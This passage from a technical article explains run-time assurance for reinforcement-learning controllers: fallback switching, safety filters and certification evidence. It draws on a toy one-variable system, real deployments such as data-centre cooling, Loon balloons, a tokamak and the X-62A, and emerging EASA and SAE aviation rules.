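The designer has to prove that the fallback avoids failure from every state in R, under the disturbances expected in operation. The prediction over the delay τ must also include everything the learned policy might do in that time. The fallback also has to start in a state where its own sensors and actuators still work. It may otherwise perform poorly, for example by being slow or wasting fuel, so engineers can choose one simple enough to verify.

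In the one-number system x′ = x + u, the fallback can be full force towards the target, u = −1 for positive x. It recovers from every state below 1, so R is the set of states smaller than 1 in size. The learned policy pushes back with at most 0.6. From x = 0.65 the state follows

x(t) = 0.6 + 0.05eᵗ,

which reaches 1 when eᵗ = 8, at t = ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Measuring, deciding and switching must all take less time than that. A monitor that waits until x = 0.95 has already used ln 7 ≈ 1.95 time units, which leaves 0.13 for the switch.

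If time is measured in seconds and the controller acts 50 times a second, 2.1 seconds is about 104 steps. In the landing benchmark, which uses a different system, the prediction-error detector took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm.

The designer can also calculate the latest safe switching point from a known delay τ. If the policy is certain to keep pushing back with a force of 0.6, that point is 0.6 + 0.4e^(−τ). If the policy might do anything, including pushing outward at full force, the point is 2e^(−τ) − 1.

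| Total delay τ | Switch before x reaches (policy pushes back with 0.6) | Switch before x reaches (policy might do anything) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | no safe point |

The entries in the middle column hold only for a frozen policy. Those in the right-hand column also hold for a policy that keeps learning, because they require no assumptions about its actions.

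Both columns are for a working actuator. If the actuator delivers only 80% of each push, the fallback can recover only from states below 0.8, and the learned policy can push back with at most 0.48. The state then takes about 0.63 time units to go from 0.65 to the point of no return, instead of 2.1. A decision module that switches at 0.81 would hand over too late, because the fault weakens the fallback as well as the learned policy.

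The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. Suppose it switches to the fallback at 0.8 and returns control to the learned policy at 0.65. Under the learned policy, the state rises to 0.8 in 1.39 time units. The fallback brings it back to 0.65 in 0.56 time units, and the cycle repeats. The system avoids failure but never reaches its target. Handing control back below 0.6 would prevent this cycle.

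### Changing the action instead of the controller

A *safety filter* leaves the learned policy in charge and alters only the actions that would break a safety condition. A common condition limits how fast the system may approach a boundary. If the boundary is x = 0.9, the filter might require

x′ ≤ 0.9 − x,

so that the permitted speed shrinks to zero at the boundary. Since x′ = x + u, this means u ≤ 0.9 − 2x. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose:

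- At x = 0.65 the limit is −0.4. The policy's −0.6 satisfies it and passes unchanged.
- At x = 0.8 the limit is −0.7, so the filter replaces −0.6 with −0.7.
- At x = 0.9 the limit is −0.9, which the actuator can still deliver.

From 0.65, the policy's own actions move the state up to 0.75. The filter then limits its speed to 0.9 − x, so the state slowly approaches 0.9 and stays near it indefinitely. The filter has kept the system safe, but only 0.1 of the actuator's force is left over, and an outward push of more than 0.1 could carry the state past the boundary. A designer can avoid this by adding a second condition that requires progress towards the target, or by combining the filter with a fallback that takes over completely.

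Filters interfere less than a full switch, which matters when the learned policy performs much better than the fallback. But they are harder to design. For a system with many state variables, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the designer has to prove that some permitted action always exists.

### When nobody can verify the fallback in advance

Requiring a proof before operation rules out many controllers that work well. The examples in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood et al., 2021) are neural networks and model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The paper replaces the requirement with checks during operation.

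One way to do this is for the fallback to propose a complete plan at each step. From x = 0.8 in the one-number system, the plan might be full force for one time unit, which brings the state to 0.46. The decision module simulates the plan and stores it if it ends in a state already known to be safe. The learned policy may then act, as long as a checked plan exists for the next state too. If a new plan fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. A bad plan from the fallback therefore does no harm, provided the module's model of the system is right and the module finishes the simulation in time.

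Another option is available if developers already know the correct action in every state. ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system whose prototype Lee and colleagues searched for failures, takes its advice from a table that its developers calculated by dynamic programming. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, while the latest versions of one common flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compressed the tables of two simplified, open-source versions into neural networks:

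1. Train a network to reproduce the table.
2. Run it on every entry in the table.
3. Store each entry the network gets wrong in a small table of exceptions.
4. In operation, look up the exceptions first, and use the network for everything else.

The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With the exceptions added, the result matched the original at every entry. It was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

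This guarantee covers the points of a grid, not the continuous range of inputs between them. An earlier version of the method checked whole boxes of inputs, but it needed 304,000 of them even with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the time to closest approach set to zero. The compressed system also reproduces any mistakes in the table, so an exact copy of the prototype's advice would lead to the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found.

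This method would work for few policies trained by reinforcement learning. Developers usually choose reinforcement learning because they can't calculate the right action for every state, so they have no table to compare the network with.

### Learned controllers on real equipment

Google's data-centre cooling combines several kinds of protection. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) mentions cooling plants as systems too complex to model properly, so a controller has to learn from the real plant. In the version Google described in 2018, neural networks predicted every five minutes how different settings would affect energy use, and the program chose among the settings that met its safety constraints. It discarded options for which the networks' predictions were too uncertain. The building's own control system then checked each command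 against its limits. Operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time, and the system reverted to them automatically if something went wrong.

This controller is a borderline case of reinforcement learning, because it predicted the results of actions instead of training a policy directly. Its average savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months in service as it collected more data. Google and DeepMind later tested a related controller, which they describe as reinforcement learning, in two commercial buildings and reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

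Learning from accumulated records is easier to supervise than changing the policy at every step. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a general scheme in which each policy runs for a while and the next one is trained on its records. The developer can test the new policy before it takes over, and can keep the old one if the new one does worse.

Alphabet's Loon project used a frozen policy to keep balloons in the stratosphere near a target location. These balloons can steer only by rising or sinking into a different wind. The policy was trained in simulated winds and then tested in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, where it kept balloons within range of the target more of the time than the conventional controller did. The simulator that Google researchers later published includes three safety layers, which override commands that would put the balloon's pressure, battery charge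 or altitude outside set limits. A bad decision usually meant the balloon drifted away from its target for a while.

Mistakes are more serious in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a single network controlled the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak, issuing commands 10,000 times a second. The network trained entirely in a simulator and did not learn during the experiments. A conventional controller first created the plasma, then handed over control at a preset time. Each experiment lasted only a few seconds. Losing the plasma ends the experiment on a small research machine but could damage a full-size reactor.

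The clearest record of failures comes from drone racing. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It lost four races by colliding with the other drone, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. Swift had trained mostly in simulation, with corrections from real flights, and its policy did not change during the races. It flew on one known track, and its camera-based perception depended on the track looking much as it had in training. Human pilots could often carry on after a crash, but Swift had never learned to. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Both drones flew on marked courses where a crash would destroy only a drone.

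The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, it carried machine-learning agents, some trained by reinforcement learning, and progressed to mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. The developers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so they were revising the agents between flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and the US defence research agency DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. Even if they had not needed to on any of the 21 flights, the chance of needing to could still be as high as 13% per flight (the 95% upper bound).

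Walking robots usually have no comparable fallback, because handing control to someone who simply stops the robot won't help once it is tipping over. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal had completed a mountain hike without falling. Its policy had learned in simulation to rely less on cameras and laser scanners when their readings conflicted with measurements from its legs. This protection is part of the policy, so it could fail when the policy does. Boston Dynamics took a more cautious approach with its commercial robot Spot, in which a learned policy sets parameters for a conventional controller that still calculates the movements.

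Only the cooling system, the balloons and Spot were in routine service; the rest were experiments. People had also set things up so that most failures would do little harm. The results are good evidence that policies trained in simulation can work on real machines, but they provide little evidence about whether a policy could safely control a machine that has no fallback and could kill someone if it failed.

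### What aviation rules admit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards rules for such cases, but these are still proposals. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning later. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide from the drone-rules website 120magl, the proposal also excludes systems that learn in operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

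The proposal needs a second part to adapt these general specifications to airworthiness, flight operations and air traffic control. Comments on the first part were due by 10 February 2026, according to 120magl. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The concept paper is meant to prepare manufacturers for later rules and is not binding.

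As a counterpart to the monitor and fallback, the draft proposes an independent oversight system that does the supervisor's job in operations without a human supervisor, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters. The summary also says EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty".

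Industry standards are more restrictive. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, and their committee presented the seventh draft in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The first issue allows only supervised learning that finishes before deployment. It goes no higher than development assurance level C, which applies to functions whose failure would seriously reduce safety margins but would not normally destroy the aircraft. Reinforcement learning is deferred to the second issue.

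A flight controller that learns by reinforcement learning, keeps learning in service and could crash the aircraft would therefore fall outside the standard's first issue for three separate reasons. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but a EUROCAE listing gives a target of 31 December 2026. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

### The evidence that authorities ask for

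Conventional flight software doesn't have to come with a measured failure rate. Its developers trace each function to a written requirement, then show by testing that the software meets it. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, they also have to show what happens with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensors. A network's parameters don't correspond to individual requirements, so regulators ask for other evidence. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions they might put to a developer. The methods described so far answer some of them only partly:

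| Question | What a developer can offer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work throughout its declared operating domain? | A bound from random tests | Failures rarer than the tests can detect, and differences between simulator and reality |
| Does the evidence cover abnormal conditions and edge cases? | Guided search and training against an adversary | Kinds of failure that the search can't reach |
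| How will the operator notice worsening performance or changed conditions? | A run-time monitor | How many real faults it will miss |
| Is the model robust? | A stability proof, if the system is small | Whether the real system matches the model in the proof |

The developer also has to combine this evidence into one argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes a six-stage method for this, AMLAS-RL, which runs from defining the safety requirements to deployment. The method organises the evidence but can't fill the gaps in the table.

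Testing alone can't show that a controller meets aviation's strictest target, which is that a failure be "extremely improbable". According to 120magl, this means less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

A monitor and fallback make accidents rarer, because both they and the policy have to fail before one happens. But they shorten testing only if the developer can provoke rescues on purpose, in a simulator or in test flights, and if these resemble the rescues needed in service. Suppose that a policy needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours and that one rescue in 1,000 fails. Accidents then happen once in a million hours. Showing that so few rescues fail takes 3,000 successful ones, and waiting for these in normal operation would take three million hours, which is as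 long as testing the accident rate directly.

In many cases, the fault that makes a rescue necessary may also disable the system that performs it. If one rescue in ten follows a sensor fault that also keeps the monitor from detecting the problem, accidents happen at least once in 10,000 hours, 100 times as often as in the first calculation.

### Whether limits and fallbacks are enough

Supporters of run-time assurance can point out that engineers need to verify only the fallback and the rule for switching to it. Nobody can prove that a large network will always act safely, but the fallback may be a few lines of code, and the switching rule may be a comparison with a threshold. Developers can then retrain the network as often as they like without repeating the proof. The F-16 system applies the same principle to a human pilot, whose behavior can't be verified either.

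Dulac-Arnold and colleagues are more sceptical. They accept that a real system may have a fallback "watchdog", but say that developers should not explicitly rely on it. Other observations in their paper support this advice. Safety violations are very rare in the records of a well-run plant, so there is little data for checking when a monitor should act. Operators have often never written down the safety limits, and a monitor can't enforce a limit that no one has specified. Wear in a motor or dirt in a pipe may not show up in any measurement until the fallback needs that part.

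The fallback can also fail. With the simulated F-16 recovery system that Kruse and colleagues tested, for example, the aircraft could still hit the ground or stall. A human fallback has limits too. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and the X-15 pilot had only 17 seconds between the start of the violent oscillations and the aircraft's breakup.

Whether a learned controller can rely on a fallback depends largely on whether the system has a safe state that a simple controller can reach in time. A cooling plant has one, because its ordinary rules can take over and at worst raise the electricity bill. A reactor tank may have one if the coolant can still remove heat faster than the reaction produces it. A humanoid robot in mid-stride often doesn't, because regaining its balance may be as hard as walking, and a fallback that could do it would need much the same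 proof as the learned policy.

Even with a good fallback, a slow switch can limit the learned policy to a small range of states. In the one-number system, if the delay is 0.5 and the designer assumes nothing about the policy, the switch has to happen at 0.21, although the learned policy can recover from every state below 0.6. To use the policy between 0.21 and 0.6, the designer has to shorten the delay or prove something about how the policy behaves.
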